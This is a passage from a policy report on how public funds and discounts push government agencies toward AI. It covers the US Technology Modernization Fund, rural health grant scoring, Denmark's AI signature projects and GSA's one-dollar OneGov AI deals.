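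| Agriculture | $52.3m | A new payroll system built around AI and automation |
| Transportation | $3.8m | AI to sort airline complaints, spot duplicates and extract records |

Nearly two thirds of the money went to the payroll system. The old system is at risk of failing, costs more to maintain each year, and runs on code that fewer and fewer programmers understand. The department would need to replace it even if AI had never existed. Calling the new system AI-based may have helped the bid, or it may just describe what vendors sell now. Either way, it would be a mistake to count the whole $52.3m as money that led an agency to adopt AI.

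The environmental review project looks similar. It merges ten systems into one, which is the sort of repair agencies have needed for years. The AI's one job is to identify which applications qualify for the fast route, and whether it is worth having depends on how hard that is. If a dozen yes-or-no questions would be enough, a web form could do the same job.

The State Department's project is the clearest case of AI as the main purchase, but the July call may not have prompted it. The project began in July, and Will reports that the fund had transferred more than half the money by the end of September. The project also builds on an earlier $18.2m investment that put generative AI on the department's networks. That investment seems at least as likely to have prompted it, because once staff had the tools, the department wanted to connect them to everything else.

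The four winners alone can't show whether AI helped a bid succeed. That would require seeing the proposals the board turned down and knowing whether agencies with good non-AI projects chose not to apply.

### The 2024 call and the price of the money

The fund had asked for AI projects before, but its 2024 call, prompted by President Biden's executive order on AI, had different terms.

| | 2024 call | July 2026 call |
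|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 24 July |
| Fast route | Pilots of up to $6m and 18 months | Early proposals encouraged |
| Testing and risk | Every proposal must have a plan for user testing, risks and measuring success | User feedback and safety rules are marks of a strong proposal |
| Repayment | At least 50% over five years | Full repayment expected |

Agencies had no deadline in 2024, so they had time to look at their alternatives. The Technology Modernization Fund also invited agencies that were still exploring to ask for help before they had a project. The fund's director mentioned in a blog post at the time that agencies could use the money to modernise old systems so that they would work with AI (Bafundo, *How TMF is helping agencies harness artificial intelligence*), so the Prepare track of 2026 expanded an existing idea.

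The 2024 call favoured AI most through its fast route. An agency with a small AI pilot got priority, wrote one proposal instead of two, and received help with buying. In return, it had to choose a supplier within 75 days of asking for bids and split the contract into periods of no more than 90 days. The agency would try several approaches and keep paying only for the ones that showed promise. This is a sensible way to avoid getting stuck with a bad AI product, but it does less to protect an agency that didn't need AI, because the approaches on trial would normally all be AI.

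The 2024 call also defined AI broadly. Its examples included digitising forms and reading scanned documents, which agencies had been doing with ordinary software for decades. A broad definition weakens the incentive to choose AI, since an agency can get the money for something close to what it already wanted. It also makes any later count of "AI projects" hard to interpret.

Repayment terms determine how much of the money is a gift. *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces how the fund's terms changed. Agencies at first had to repay the money within five years, plus a fee. The General Services Administration (GSA) dropped the fee after Congress added $1bn to the fund in March 2021. In July 2022, GAO concluded that the law let officials accept less than full repayment. GSA set a minimum of 50% in February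 2024, and the terms shifted toward full repayment in May 2025.

At the same 3.5% discount rate as in the claims example, an agency that receives $6m for a pilot and repays half of it in five equal annual instalments gets the equivalent of a gift of about $3.3m. If it repays the full amount over the same period, the gift is worth about $0.6m, so the move to full repayment removed more than four fifths of the subsidy.

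Neither rate was specific to AI. The 50% minimum applied to all new investments, so in 2024 an agency faced the same minimum repayment for an AI project as for a new payroll system. The AI calls therefore favoured AI over other IT projects mainly through attention and speed rather than cheaper funding. The fund did make AI cheaper relative to options it doesn't cover, such as hiring staff or changing a rule, but that advantage is now small for agencies that repay in full. Agencies have an incentive to repay in full because the fund counts a higher repayment rate in a proposal's favour. The fund can still make exceptions for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation problems, and GSA still tailors the repayment schedule to each project.

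Full repayment ought to make agencies more careful, but the benefits they forecast often don't produce cash to repay with. The State Department's project is supposed to save more than 100,000 staff hours a year, worth about $15m in the first year and $20m in the second. Repaying the $17.3m in full over five years would take about $3.5m a year in cash. Saved hours produce cash only if the department employs fewer people or cuts a contract, but agencies have to repay whether or not any savings appear. Of the 68 projects in the fund's portfolio that GAO examined, 37 expected no cost savings, though many had other aims such as better security.

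### Points for technology in rural health

In 2025 Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives US states $50bn over five years to improve rural health care. It shows how a grant can favour technology without reserving money for it.

Congress named AI in the law itself. According to the American Medical Association's *Rural health transformation program summary*, states must carry out at least three of ten listed activities. One is training and technical help for hospitals that adopt technology, "including remote monitoring, robotics, artificial intelligence, and other advanced technologies". A state can skip that activity and choose others, such as recruiting clinicians and treating opioid addiction. The statute therefore permits and somewhat encourages the use of AI, but does not require it.

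The scoring has more influence. *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), the funding notice from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), explains how the agency divides $10bn a year. It shares half equally among the states and distributes the other half by points. Half of the points depend on facts such as the size of the rural population, and the rest depend on 16 factors covering the state's policies and plans.

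Three of the 16 factors concern technology: remote care, data infrastructure, and consumer-facing tools. Each carries 3.75% of the points. CMS gives symptom checkers and AI chatbots as examples when it explains why consumer tools matter. Applicants can also earn credit for technological innovation under the factor for community-based care.

CMS fixes each factor's share of the money and divides it among the states according to their scores. The consumer-technology factor is worth 3.75% of $5bn, or $187.5m a year. That averages $3.75m per state, but if a state proposes nothing for this factor, its part goes to the others. The three technology factors together are worth $562.5m a year. Some of that money is for existing policies and good data reporting, which leaves about $420m a year, or an average of $8.4m per state, for technology projects.

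The average state receives $200m a year in total, so technology projects account for roughly 4% of a typical award. That is a real incentive, but small relative to the programme. Recruiting staff carries the same weight as consumer technology, and a state could meet the technology factors with video appointments and better record-sharing, without buying any AI. CMS also scores the quality of the plan, so a fairly modest project might earn most of the points.

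CMS told states that they didn't have to spend money on every factor, but at least one state read the funding notice as a push to cover them all. *Key Elements of the CMS Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2025), a briefing on the programme by the West Virginia Governor's Office, said that innovation was critical to maximising the score and that the way CMS spread the points would require initiatives to address all the factors. Both statements are accurate, since a state may leave out a factor but gets less money if it does.

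The marking scheme may also favour big changes over small ones. Reviewers score each initiative out of 100, with 20 points for strategy. Investments that would bring small, incremental changes get at most 4 of those 20, while a plan to "structurally transform" rural care gets 15 or more. A simpler referral form would almost certainly count as incremental. It might still do well on the other 80 points, which cover the work plan, the expected outcomes, the impact on residents, and whether the initiative can last beyond the grant. A proposal to hire people could lose points on that last criterion, because someone has to pay them after the grant ends. An AI subscription has the same problem, although a state may find it easier to promise that software will save enough to cover its cost.

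CMS also limits some of the alternatives. States can spend no more than 15% of their money on payments to health care providers and 20% on buildings and equipment, and they can't use it to replace existing spending on salaries. These rules make sense, since a state might otherwise use the grant to cover gaps in its budget. A state can also spend at most 5% on replacing an electronic records system that already met the standards of the HITECH programme. So a hospital with a poor but certified records system may find it easier to get money for a new tool on top of it than for fixing the system.

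The terms that apply after the award may do the most to hold states to their plans. CMS recalculates the plan-based scores every year according to the state's progress on its promises, and it can withhold or recover money if the state doesn't follow through. It will consider a change of activities only in rare and extenuating circumstances. A state that put an AI chatbot in its plan in November 2025 therefore has a reason to keep it in 2027, even if a nurse phone line has started to look better. In the later years CMS will also judge projects on whether they have improved access, health or costs, so a chatbot that does nothing for patients should start to lose points. How well that works will depend on how strictly CMS measures results.

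### Terms that suit one supplier

A funder can also favour a particular product, intentionally or not. Suppose a fund for claims agencies will pay only for triage systems that 20 other agencies already use, and only one system on the market has that many customers. The requirement may be prudent, but it leaves the agency with no other supplier, so the vendor has little reason to lower its price and can keep part of the subsidy.

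The usual safeguard is open competition, and the Technology Modernization Fund has a good record on this. GAO checked 177 contract actions from projects with recent investments and found that agencies had used competitive procedures for 154 of them, covering 96% of the money, and had documented an authorised exception for each of the other 23. But competition starts after someone has written the requirements, which can describe a product that only one firm sells even when any firm can bid. Competition between AI vendors also doesn't test whether the agency needed AI.

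Funders sometimes name companies in funding notices. Bateyko and Levy describe a disaster response programme in which NASA and USAID praised earlier recipients for working with Google and using its machine learning platforms, and encouraged new applicants to seek similar partnerships. Applicants could still choose another partner, but some may have felt safer choosing Google.

Vendors can also get involved before a public body has settled on its plan. In *CMS's Rural Health Transformation Fund*, the law and consulting firm Manatt advised health technology companies on how to approach the rural programme. Most states had asked the public for ideas, and Manatt told companies to respond to open requests and use closed ones to see where their products might fit. Applications were due in November, so it urged companies to contact the states straight away.

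This isn't improper, since state officials had a few weeks to write plans worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies know things about their products that officials don't. But a clinic that wants two more nurses is unlikely to have a sales team, so the ideas that reach officials in those weeks will probably include more software than the need alone would justify. Manatt's advice isn't evidence that any company changed a state's plan. Comparing what vendors sent in with what the states then proposed would be one way to find out.

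## What became of projects paid for by AI funds?

A public body that wins an AI grant still has to build or buy the system, check that the law allows it, and find money to run it once the grant is spent. Denmark is a good place to see how often public bodies succeed, because one national fund there paid for 40 AI projects between 2020 and 2022 and the outcome of each is on record.

The Danish government set up the fund in 2019 with KL, the association of municipalities, and Danish Regions, which represents the hospital authorities. It backed 20 municipal and 20 regional projects, known as signature projects. According to Laage-Thomsen and Ratner's *Kunstig intelligens i den offentlige forvaltning* (2025), the fund held 187m kroner (roughly £21m), about the same as the English chest fund described earlier. The average project had a budget of 4.68m kroner and was planned to last 2.3 years.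 Laage-Thomsen and Ratner estimate that the 40 projects made up close to half of all AI trials in Danish municipalities and regions.

The funding seems to have changed at least some decisions. Several municipalities and regions told evaluators that they could not have funded their projects from their own budgets. Grant recipients have some reason to say this, but the claim is plausible for bodies that had spent hardly anything on AI before.

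In a later survey, 88% of teams said they had developed their AI for the project, often with a supplier or a university, and only 9% had bought it. All 40 projects involved machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past data, and none used generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. A council that buys a finished chatbot today needs much less data of its own, so the Danish results are probably a poor guide to how such a purchase would turn out.

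### How many came into use

The main source is *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024), an evaluation that Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) commissioned with KL and Danish Regions. In spring 2024 the evaluators collected 34 questionnaires from project teams, which covered 37 projects because three had continued as later signature projects. For two others, the staff who knew the project had left, so the agency filled in some answers from old reports. The last project never started. The evaluators also invited ten teams to a focus group, but only four municipalities and no hospitals took part.

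Thirty-four teams reported on their own work. Of these, 82% reported better skills, 79% reported problems with data and 68% reported legal problems. Only nine teams (26%) said their project had made anything more efficient.

By spring 2024, six projects had finished and were in use, 16 had finished without coming into use, and 18 were still running. *Signature projects with artificial intelligence in the regions and municipalities*, an English summary from the Agency for Digital Government, also counts 22 completed and 18 ongoing projects. The evaluation and the agency's shorter Danish version both also give a figure of 15 projects still running, which most likely leaves out three running projects that had already reported savings and that both texts count separately.

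Twenty-two projects had finished, but the evaluation also describes 22 projects as either in use or likely to be. The second figure seems to combine the six in use, five that continued after their grants ended, and 11 others still under way. A reader who confused the two figures could wrongly conclude that all 22 finished projects had succeeded.

Three of the 16 unused projects fed into another signature project, so the other 13 ended without a successor from the fund. The table combines the evaluation's list of outcomes with the starting years in *Bilag 1. Oversigt over signaturprojekterne*, the appendix to Laage-Thomsen and Ratner's study.

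| Status in spring 2024 | Started 2020 | Started 2021 | Started 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and in use | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Finished, continued in another signature project | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Finished and not in use | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Still running | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| All | 15 | 13 | 12 | 40 |

Of the 20 municipal projects, six came into use, ten ended unused, one continued in another project and three were still running. Those six were the only projects in use. Of the 18 projects still running, 15 were regional health projects, which often have to complete clinical trials before they can be used, so it is too early to judge the hospitals on these figures.

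A count also depends on what qualifies as "in use". Laage-Thomsen and Ratner looked at the projects in summer 2023, when 21 had finished or gone into operation. They classed four as fully implemented, eight as partly implemented or on trial, and nine as not implemented. Their appendix lists a hospital tool that predicts complications after bowel cancer surgery as in use by February 2023, but the evaluation still listed it as being tested a year later. The evaluation also counted SmartChest, which reads chest X-rays, as an ongoing project although it was already in operation.

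A later tally looks much better. DK Nyt reports that KL's map of municipal AI projects has grown from 94 projects in June 2024 to 147, with six in ten in operation. But municipalities submit their own projects, and they are presumably less keen to report abandoned ones. The map suggests that Danish municipalities are getting more AI into use, but it also covers projects outside the fund, and because the figures don't separate projects with grants from those without, they can't show whether subsidised projects do better or worse than others.

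### What the successful projects run on

Copenhagen has one of the six projects in use. The city wanted to use machine learning to check building applications for missing documents and to show caseworkers similar past decisions. It could not finish the machine learning parts because of Schrems II, a European court ruling that restricts sending personal data to the United States. It went ahead with seven "robots", ordinary programs that follow fixed rules to carry out routine steps of casework.

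Digitaliseringsstyrelsen reports that the robots save the equivalent of five full-time staff, cut 18 minutes from the registration of each case, and get cases ready for screening 1.2 days sooner. This is the most concrete staff saving in the evaluation, and it came from a system without machine learning. These gains can't all be credited to the fund, because Copenhagen ran the project alongside another that it paid for itself. The robots also do a different job from the one planned for the AI, so their success doesn't show that the AI would have added nothing. In its shorter version, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen writes that Copenhagen introduced algorithms and trained staff in AI, but doesn't mention the legal obstacle.

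FleetOptimiser, from Syddjurs, is the most widely used product of the fund. It simulates trips that municipal staff have already made and works out how many cars and bicycles those trips require. Aarhus tried it on home care and found that the service had 13 more cars than it needed. The city cut the fleet by 30% and expected this to save 3m kroner over five years.

FleetOptimiser consists mostly of rules and calculations that people wrote, rather than patterns learned from data. According to *Bilag 1. Oversigt over signaturprojekterne*, the team reported that it had done its best to ensure that substantial parts of the product could be called AI. Little else in the Danish record comes as close to showing that an AI fund influenced a project's design. If the team only chose its words carefully, it did no harm, and the municipalities got a useful tool. If it added machine learning to satisfy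 the fund, it spent money on something the job didn't need. Either way, counting the cars in use at the busiest hour of each day might have revealed much of the same surplus in Aarhus.

The other four projects depend more clearly on machine learning:

- **Roskilde** built Kiri, a telephone assistant that can answer about 800 questions. It saves the municipality about 500 calls a month and gives a correct answer in 72% of conversations.
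- **Norddjurs** built SmartMail, which sorts incoming post and sends 80% of it on to a department. An attempt to make it file the post as well ran into varying local practices and turned out to have little value.
- **Sønderborg** built RefCase, which picks out diagnoses in applications for personal aids and finds similar past cases.
- **Sønderborg** also built a tool that marks information staff may need to remove before they release documents to the public. Early experience suggests it could halve the time this takes.

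The evaluators counted the last of these as in use when it was only just going into operation in two municipalities. Sønderborg's staff had been slow to take it up, although it was free and came with training. Some distrusted the language model, and the tool wasn't well connected to their case system. The municipality commissioned an anthropological study to find out what was stopping them.

RefCase also brought a benefit that had little to do with AI. Before building it, Sønderborg examined its data and found that caseworkers were using more systems than they needed. It closed two of them and moved more of the work into a third, and staff began to handle cases more uniformly. These changes may partly explain why casework in Sønderborg became faster. The municipality could have made them without an AI grant, but it hadn't done so until the AI project gave it a reason to examine its data.

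### Where something simpler was enough

None of the project outcomes includes a planned comparison between AI and a simpler way of doing the same job. The only evidence is accidental and comes from projects where the AI part failed and something simpler was left.

A hospital in Randers wanted to forecast how full its wards would be, but the forecasts weren't useful, and the project closed during the pandemic. The hospital then appears to have carried on with live information about occupied beds and outstanding tasks, according to *Bilag 1. Oversigt over signaturprojekterne*. That may be nearly all a nurse needs to find a free bed the same day, but a manager planning next week's shifts would still want a forecast.

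In Copenhagen, a project to manage heating and ventilation collected sensor data from the city's buildings. The data showed that some buildings weren't working properly, so the city changed how it serviced them. The city also reported energy savings from the project, but nobody has worked out how much came from the AI and how much from finding faulty equipment.

Better hardware can also be an alternative to AI. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen is developing AI that cleans up PET scans, which are images made with a radioactive tracer. For one type of examination, the model allowed scans with 5% of the usual dose, or in one or two minutes instead of 20. But the team warned that new scanners may improve so much that they won't need AI to reduce the dose.

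Aarhus's project was meant to pick out the urgent cases among reports of concern sent to social services. The municipality later told the evaluators that it had not examined the need properly and had ended up trying to streamline "a practice that was already running fine".

These cases show that some projects had simpler options, but they are little evidence of how common that was. Where the AI worked, nobody had a reason to find out whether the simpler parts would have been enough on their own.

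### Why the others stopped

Among the 16 projects that finished without coming into use, the main reason given was the law in four cases and, in another four, that the system didn't perform well enough to be worth using. The remaining eight had problems with resources, data or organisation.

Køge's project is the clearest example of one that failed for legal reasons. The municipality built a model to warn home-care nurses which of their patients were likely to go into hospital within 30 days. It predicted about half of the admissions, and about 80% of its warnings were right. Nurses had tried it in their daily work. But Denmark's data protection authority regards this kind of prediction as profiling, which needs clear support in the law governing the service, and Køge could not find that support.

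Küçüksu and Olsen, in *AI i den offentlige sektor*, argue that Denmark's fragmented rules have created a "digital graveyard" of AI and automation projects. The evaluation partly supports this, because the law was the main obstacle for a quarter of the unused projects and made others worse. For legal reasons, the Aarhus model could read only the report of concern itself, so it had less information than the caseworkers it was supposed to help, who could look at other records. Caseworkers also judged similar reports differently, which made it hard for the model to find a consistent pattern. In the shorter version, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen adds that staff didn't think the benefit justified the ethical risks.

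All four projects on unemployment ended without coming into use, and the law explains only part of this.

Frederiksberg first wanted a tool to help decide whether people who missed a meeting should lose some of their benefits, but dropped the idea because the tool would have replaced individual judgement with a rule. It then built a model to predict who would be unemployed only briefly. In 2022, the data protection authority ruled that municipalities had no legal basis for this type of profiling. Around the same time, a reform ended job centres' role in people's first months of unemployment, which also removed much of the need for the model.

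Odense's tool looked for people whose education and work experience were similar to a jobseeker's and recommended the job programmes those people had been given. Its recommendations therefore reflected caseworkers' past choices, which were not necessarily the ones that got people into work. After a pilot, the municipality concluded that the tool was neither statistically reliable nor useful enough.

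Syddjurs stopped trying to predict which unemployed people's cases would go badly and used the rest of the project to map bottlenecks in casework. Copenhagen gave up on matching people to vacancies, and only then wrote a paper on whether AI could be useful there at all.

In the survey, 56% of teams reported trouble with the problem they had chosen, and only about half agreed that they had examined it well enough before starting. At that stage, more than half had not involved the professionals who do the work. One municipality in the focus group said it had hoped AI would solve one of its hardest problems, which contributed to a poor choice.

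This would be expected if some bodies got a grant for AI and then looked for somewhere to use it, but it is also common in IT projects that no AI fund has paid for. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen describes the problems with resources and organisation as classic ones for IT, and it has no comparison group of ordinary software projects from the same municipalities. Still, it advises managers to start with simple, high-volume administrative work and to choose projects according to need rather than which ones are most exciting, which suggests that need did not always come first.

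A fund that follows that advice may get more AI into use, but it may also displace non-AI options more often where they would have been adequate. The AI projects that came into use were mostly in administration and technical services, where the legal problems are smaller. These are also the areas where a web form, a fixed rule or a better case system is most likely to do the job.

### Who paid when the grant ran out

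The fund paid for development, but the municipalities and regions had to cover the running costs from their own budgets. Some teams had not budgeted for retraining the model on new data, or for further legal advice as the system changed. A hospital team in the capital region asked who should pay for an algorithm once it was in use, and whether it was worth the money.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen gives two possible reasons why projects got stuck at this point. The organisation may have failed to set money aside in time, or it may have compared the AI with other new systems and preferred something else. The difference matters for judging the fund, because in the first case poor planning may end a useful project, while in the second the organisation rejects the AI the first time it has to compete for ordinary funding. The survey doesn't show how many projects belong to each group.

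The DESERT project at Lillebælt Hospital illustrates how hard it is to tell what became of these projects. The hospital developed a system that uses blood and urine tests to spot life-threatening conditions in emergency patients. It expected correct diagnoses to reduce deaths among these patients by 10% to 20%, and fewer readmissions to save up to 22.7m kroner a year. The system still needed an independent check that it works, but the hospital said it didn't have the resources for one.

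The average health project in the fund had a budget of 5.11m kroner. If the hospital's forecast were right, the savings would cover a project of that size in about three months, so it is strange that nobody paid for the validation. Perhaps managers didn't believe the forecast. Or perhaps they did, but fewer readmissions would free up beds rather than produce cash to pay for the validation. A funder could have covered it fairly cheaply by reserving part of the grant.

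The evaluation nevertheless includes DESERT among five projects that continued after their grant, and treats this as a sign that they were valuable enough for the organisations to put in new money. A flood-warning project in Jammerbugt is also among the five, although the evaluation's own project list records only that the municipality would like to continue. The claim looks solid for the other three projects, which concern knee X-rays, prostate cancer and the use of school buildings.

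Some of the successful projects needed more outside money too. FleetOptimiser received further funding in late 2022 to help it spread, and SmartMail received two grants from the fund. A hospital in Horsens that was testing a tool to detect critical illness had trouble getting real-time data, and it was unclear whether the hospital could put the tool into use without another grant.

### Unsuitable AI or useful lessons?

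The fund spent 187m kroner, and by 2024 six systems were in use, one of which had no working machine learning. Thirteen projects ended unused and without a successor. If each had the average budget, together they cost around 61m kroner.

Learning was one of the fund's official aims, and a pilot can meet that aim by showing that a tool doesn't work. If a municipality spends 5m kroner to find this out, and 97 others then leave the tool alone, the money was well spent. By that standard, the share of projects in use is the wrong measure, and a fund in which every project succeeded would probably have been too cautious.

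Some of the evidence fits this more favourable view. The six systems in use had spread to about two dozen places by 2024, including 12 authorities for FleetOptimiser and seven municipalities for SmartMail. Results also improved over time: of the projects that had finished by spring 2024, one of ten from the 2020 round was in use, compared with three of seven from 2021 and two of five from 2022. Teams may have learned from earlier rounds. However, the fund had begun to favour more experienced applicants and ideas that could spread, and one of the two 2022 projects in use was SmartMail, which began in 2020.

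The 82% who reported better skills are weaker evidence than they appear, because the teams assessed themselves and almost anyone who spends two years on an AI project will know more about AI at the end. The skills benefit the public only if they lead to better decisions later, including decisions not to use AI. Aalborg said it had learned where it could and could not get benefits, which is the kind of lesson that could inform those decisions. The evaluators could not survey two of the teams because the people who knew the projects had left, so some of what those teams learned may have been lost.

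The fund also paid for similar legal analyses several times, as municipalities carried them out in parallel and at least six projects hired outside lawyers. Aarhus could not get a clear answer from its own data protection officer, a law firm, KL or the agency. A focus group participant said they would get nowhere if every municipality had to spend time and money on this. The four unemployment projects had budgets averaging 4.9m kroner, or almost 20m in total, and a good legal opinion would have cost far less.

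The law was unclear at the start, and the data protection authority clarified it partly by ruling on real municipal tools, so some municipalities had to go first. But that justifies only one or two projects in each legally doubtful area, while the others wait for the ruling.

The fund most likely produced real knowledge but paid too much for it, and some of the projects were probably poor candidates for AI from the start. How many is still a guess, though better records could narrow the estimate.

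The most useful record would show when each team discovered the problem that ended its project and how much it had spent by then. A pilot that stops after a month because the law forbids the tool loses little money. Køge reached the same answer at greater expense, after building three algorithms and testing one with nurses. Funders can limit such losses by releasing money in stages.

It would also help to know what happened to applicants the fund turned down. If most of them later solved their problems with more staff, ordinary software or a changed procedure, the winners probably didn't need AI either. If most still had the same problems in 2024, the case for the fund is stronger, even if few of its projects had come into use.

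Evaluating the systems in use would require measuring the work before the AI was introduced, then comparing the AI with a version without it. For example, a trial lasting a few weeks could compare SmartMail with a web form on which residents choose the department themselves. If the form sent 75% of messages to the right place, municipalities could decide whether a few more percentage points of accuracy were worth the cost of running a model.

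## What do one-dollar AI deals do to an agency's choice?

A vendor discount can be a better deal for the public than a grant of the same size. Taxpayers still fund the AI that a council buys with a ministry's money, but when an AI company charges a federal agency one dollar for a product it usually sells for millions, the company bears the loss and the public gains for as long as the price lasts. The danger is that the agency will later start paying a normal price for something it might never have bought at that price.

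### From one dollar to half price

GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to negotiate a single price for the whole government, because agencies had often paid different amounts for the same software. The AI deals started that August, when OpenAI offered a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, for $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude and also opened the offer to Congress and the courts. On 21 August GSA added Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency. In September GSA announced that xAI would supply its Grok models for $0.42 over 18 months, along with engineers to help agencies build them into their work.

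Perplexity, an AI search engine, charged even less, at $0.25, and Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for the first year, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*, a list of the offers. The list gives Claude's price as $1 per user rather than per agency, so an agency with 50,000 staff would pay $50,000 instead of $1, which is still very little for software on that scale.

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). The offers for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were then due to end on 30 September. In August, agencies still couldn't look up the price after that date. Google's terms required customers to renew at a per-user price, OpenAI's referred to tiers based on the number of users, and Anthropic's gave only the end date. The federal budget year starts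 on 1 October, so agencies had to plan the new year's budget without a price.

OpenAI was the first company to reach a deal. In September, GSA announced a 50% discount on usage from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and there is no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can also use the deal.

Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month. On 27 October GSA announced that the company would give agencies 40% off usage, also with no minimum (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). Google has kept its promotional price for longer, extending the offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026). Grok's first offer runs until March 2027, so agencies don't yet know what Gemini or Grok will cost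 after the spring.

### What the savings figure measures

GSA puts OneGov's total savings at about $1.68bn. It attributes about $1.4bn of that to AI agreements that expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The AI savings work out at about $400 per employee.

*GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) reports that AI platforms typically cost businesses $20 to $35 per user per month, or $240 to $420 a year. The claimed saving is therefore close to what the government would have saved if it had otherwise bought a fairly expensive subscription for every one of those employees. GSA's announcement doesn't explain the calculation, and some employees have access to several products, so the match could be a coincidence. But any saving measured against list price assumes that the buyer would otherwise have paid it.

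If agencies would otherwise have bought subscriptions for one employee in ten, the deals saved them $140m. The other 3.15 million employees got a tool that their agencies wouldn't have paid $400 for, so each of those subscriptions was probably worth between nothing and $400. The total benefit would then be between $140m and $1.4bn, before subtracting the cost of training staff and connecting the tools to existing systems. It could be higher if agencies valued the subscriptions at more than $400 each but had no budget for them.

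Access also isn't the same as use. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over a million users across federal, state and local government, far fewer than 3.5 million.

Measuring savings against list price works better for software that agencies already needed. The Department of Transportation moved to Google's email and document software under a five-year, $89m contract, according to FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. The department needed email anyway, so a discount is mostly a real saving. A good test for all of these deals comes from Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, who told FedScoop that a deal is good only if the agency gets something it needs for less than it was willing to pay.

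### How a promotional price works on a buyer

An official who wants to spend $4m on software normally has to explain why, and someone may ask about cheaper ways to do the job. A $1 purchase needs almost no justification. GSA has already negotiated the terms and the product is on an existing contract. Turning it down looks harder to defend than accepting it.

One-dollar deals can change what agencies look for. Brian Peltier, the chief AI officer of the Social Security Administration, said approvingly that OneGov would lead agencies to consider "not just what do we want, but what's out there on that marketplace" that they could bring in faster. Speed is an advantage, and Peltier was talking about modernisation in general. But an agency that starts from the list of discounts will find plenty of AI there, and may overlook options that aren't on the list, such as hiring more clerks or shortening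 forms.

In a March 2026 paper on the OneGov prices, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues that the main drawback may be behavioural lock-in, where nothing technical stops an agency from leaving but people don't want to. Staff save projects in an AI tool, learn how to phrase requests and redesign their routines around it. Tillipman told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, according to FedScoop.

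The agency may also lose its other ways of doing the work. If an AI assistant drafts its letters, a manager has less reason to replace an editor who retires. This step is the least documented, because the deals are barely a year old and federal agencies have cut staff for many other reasons over the same period.

By the time the price goes up, the agency has more to lose from leaving, and the vendor is aware of this. Tillipman writes that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

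An invented example shows how sensible decisions at each stage can add up to a bad one. An agency with 1,000 staff pays an editor $120,000 a year to maintain a library of standard letters. A vendor offers an AI assistant that would produce equally good letters for $1 in the first year and $180,000 a year after that, half the list price. Setup and staff training would cost another $60,000.

| What the agency pays | AI assistant | Editor and standard letters |
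|---|---|---|
| Year one | $60,001 | $120,000 |
| All three years | $420,001 | $360,000 |
| Years two and three, after a year of using AI | $360,000 | $390,000 |

An official who looks only at the first year picks the AI because it costs half as much as the editor, even though the editor would be $60,000 cheaper over three years. A year later, the editor has gone and the letters are out of date. Going back to an editor for the remaining two years would cost $390,000, including $150,000 for recruiting, rewriting and retraining. Keeping the AI would cost less, so the agency sensibly stays with it.

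The year of dependence also lets the vendor charge more. An agency that considered all three years from the start would accept the AI only if the later price were below about $150,000 a year. After using the AI for a year, the agency will pay up to $195,000, because going back is cheaper only above that price.

The agency could protect itself by keeping the editor during the trial. That would bring the first year's cost to $180,000, even though the software is nearly free. The trial might still be worth the money if the agency is unsure how good the AI will be. If the AI saved $50,000 a year more in staff time than the standard letters, it would be the better choice over the three years.

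Under section 3.501 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials should guard against "buying-in", where a company bids below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later through overpriced changes or follow-on contracts. The main remedy is to get a price commitment for as much of the programme as practical before starting. Tillipman applies this rule to OneGov, and the first half of the definition fits well, since $1 can't cover the cost of running a chatbot for a whole department.

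The second half is harder to establish. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, worried that the price would go from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute". Renewal prices so far are nowhere near that and are well below list price. OpenAI and Anthropic don't look like they are overcharging to recover a year of losses. But the companies set the list prices themselves, and a 50% discount can still produce a large bill if staff spent the $1 year learning to use the tool for everything. Agencies also have limited money for a new bill, because they typically spend about 80% of their IT budgets on running and maintaining existing systems.

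An agency could get a fair renewal price and still have been wrong to adopt AI. In the example, the vendor charges half its list price after the first year, yet the agency ends up with the more expensive option.

### The protest by Ask Sage

Ask Sage, a small Virginia firm that sells its own generative AI platform to organisations, tried to stop the deals. On 15 August 2025 it filed protests (formal complaints about federal contracts, decided by GAO) against the ChatGPT and Claude offers. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, argued that these were one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five", according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). The company also alleged that the deals broke rules on security, competition and commercial pricing. It then filed a third protest, over Gemini, according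 to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

GAO dismissed the first two protests on 18 December 2025 without considering whether the prices were lawful, because GSA had made the offers by changing the price list in an existing contract. That contract already included OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and is held by Carahsoft, a reseller that also carries more than 300 other companies' products. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO generally doesn't review changes to existing contracts. It makes an exception for changes that go beyond a contract's original scope, but only an actual or potential bidder for the main contract can invoke it. Ask Sage also sells through Carahsoft, which made it a supplier rather than a bidder. GAO rejected the Claude protest in nearly identical terms.

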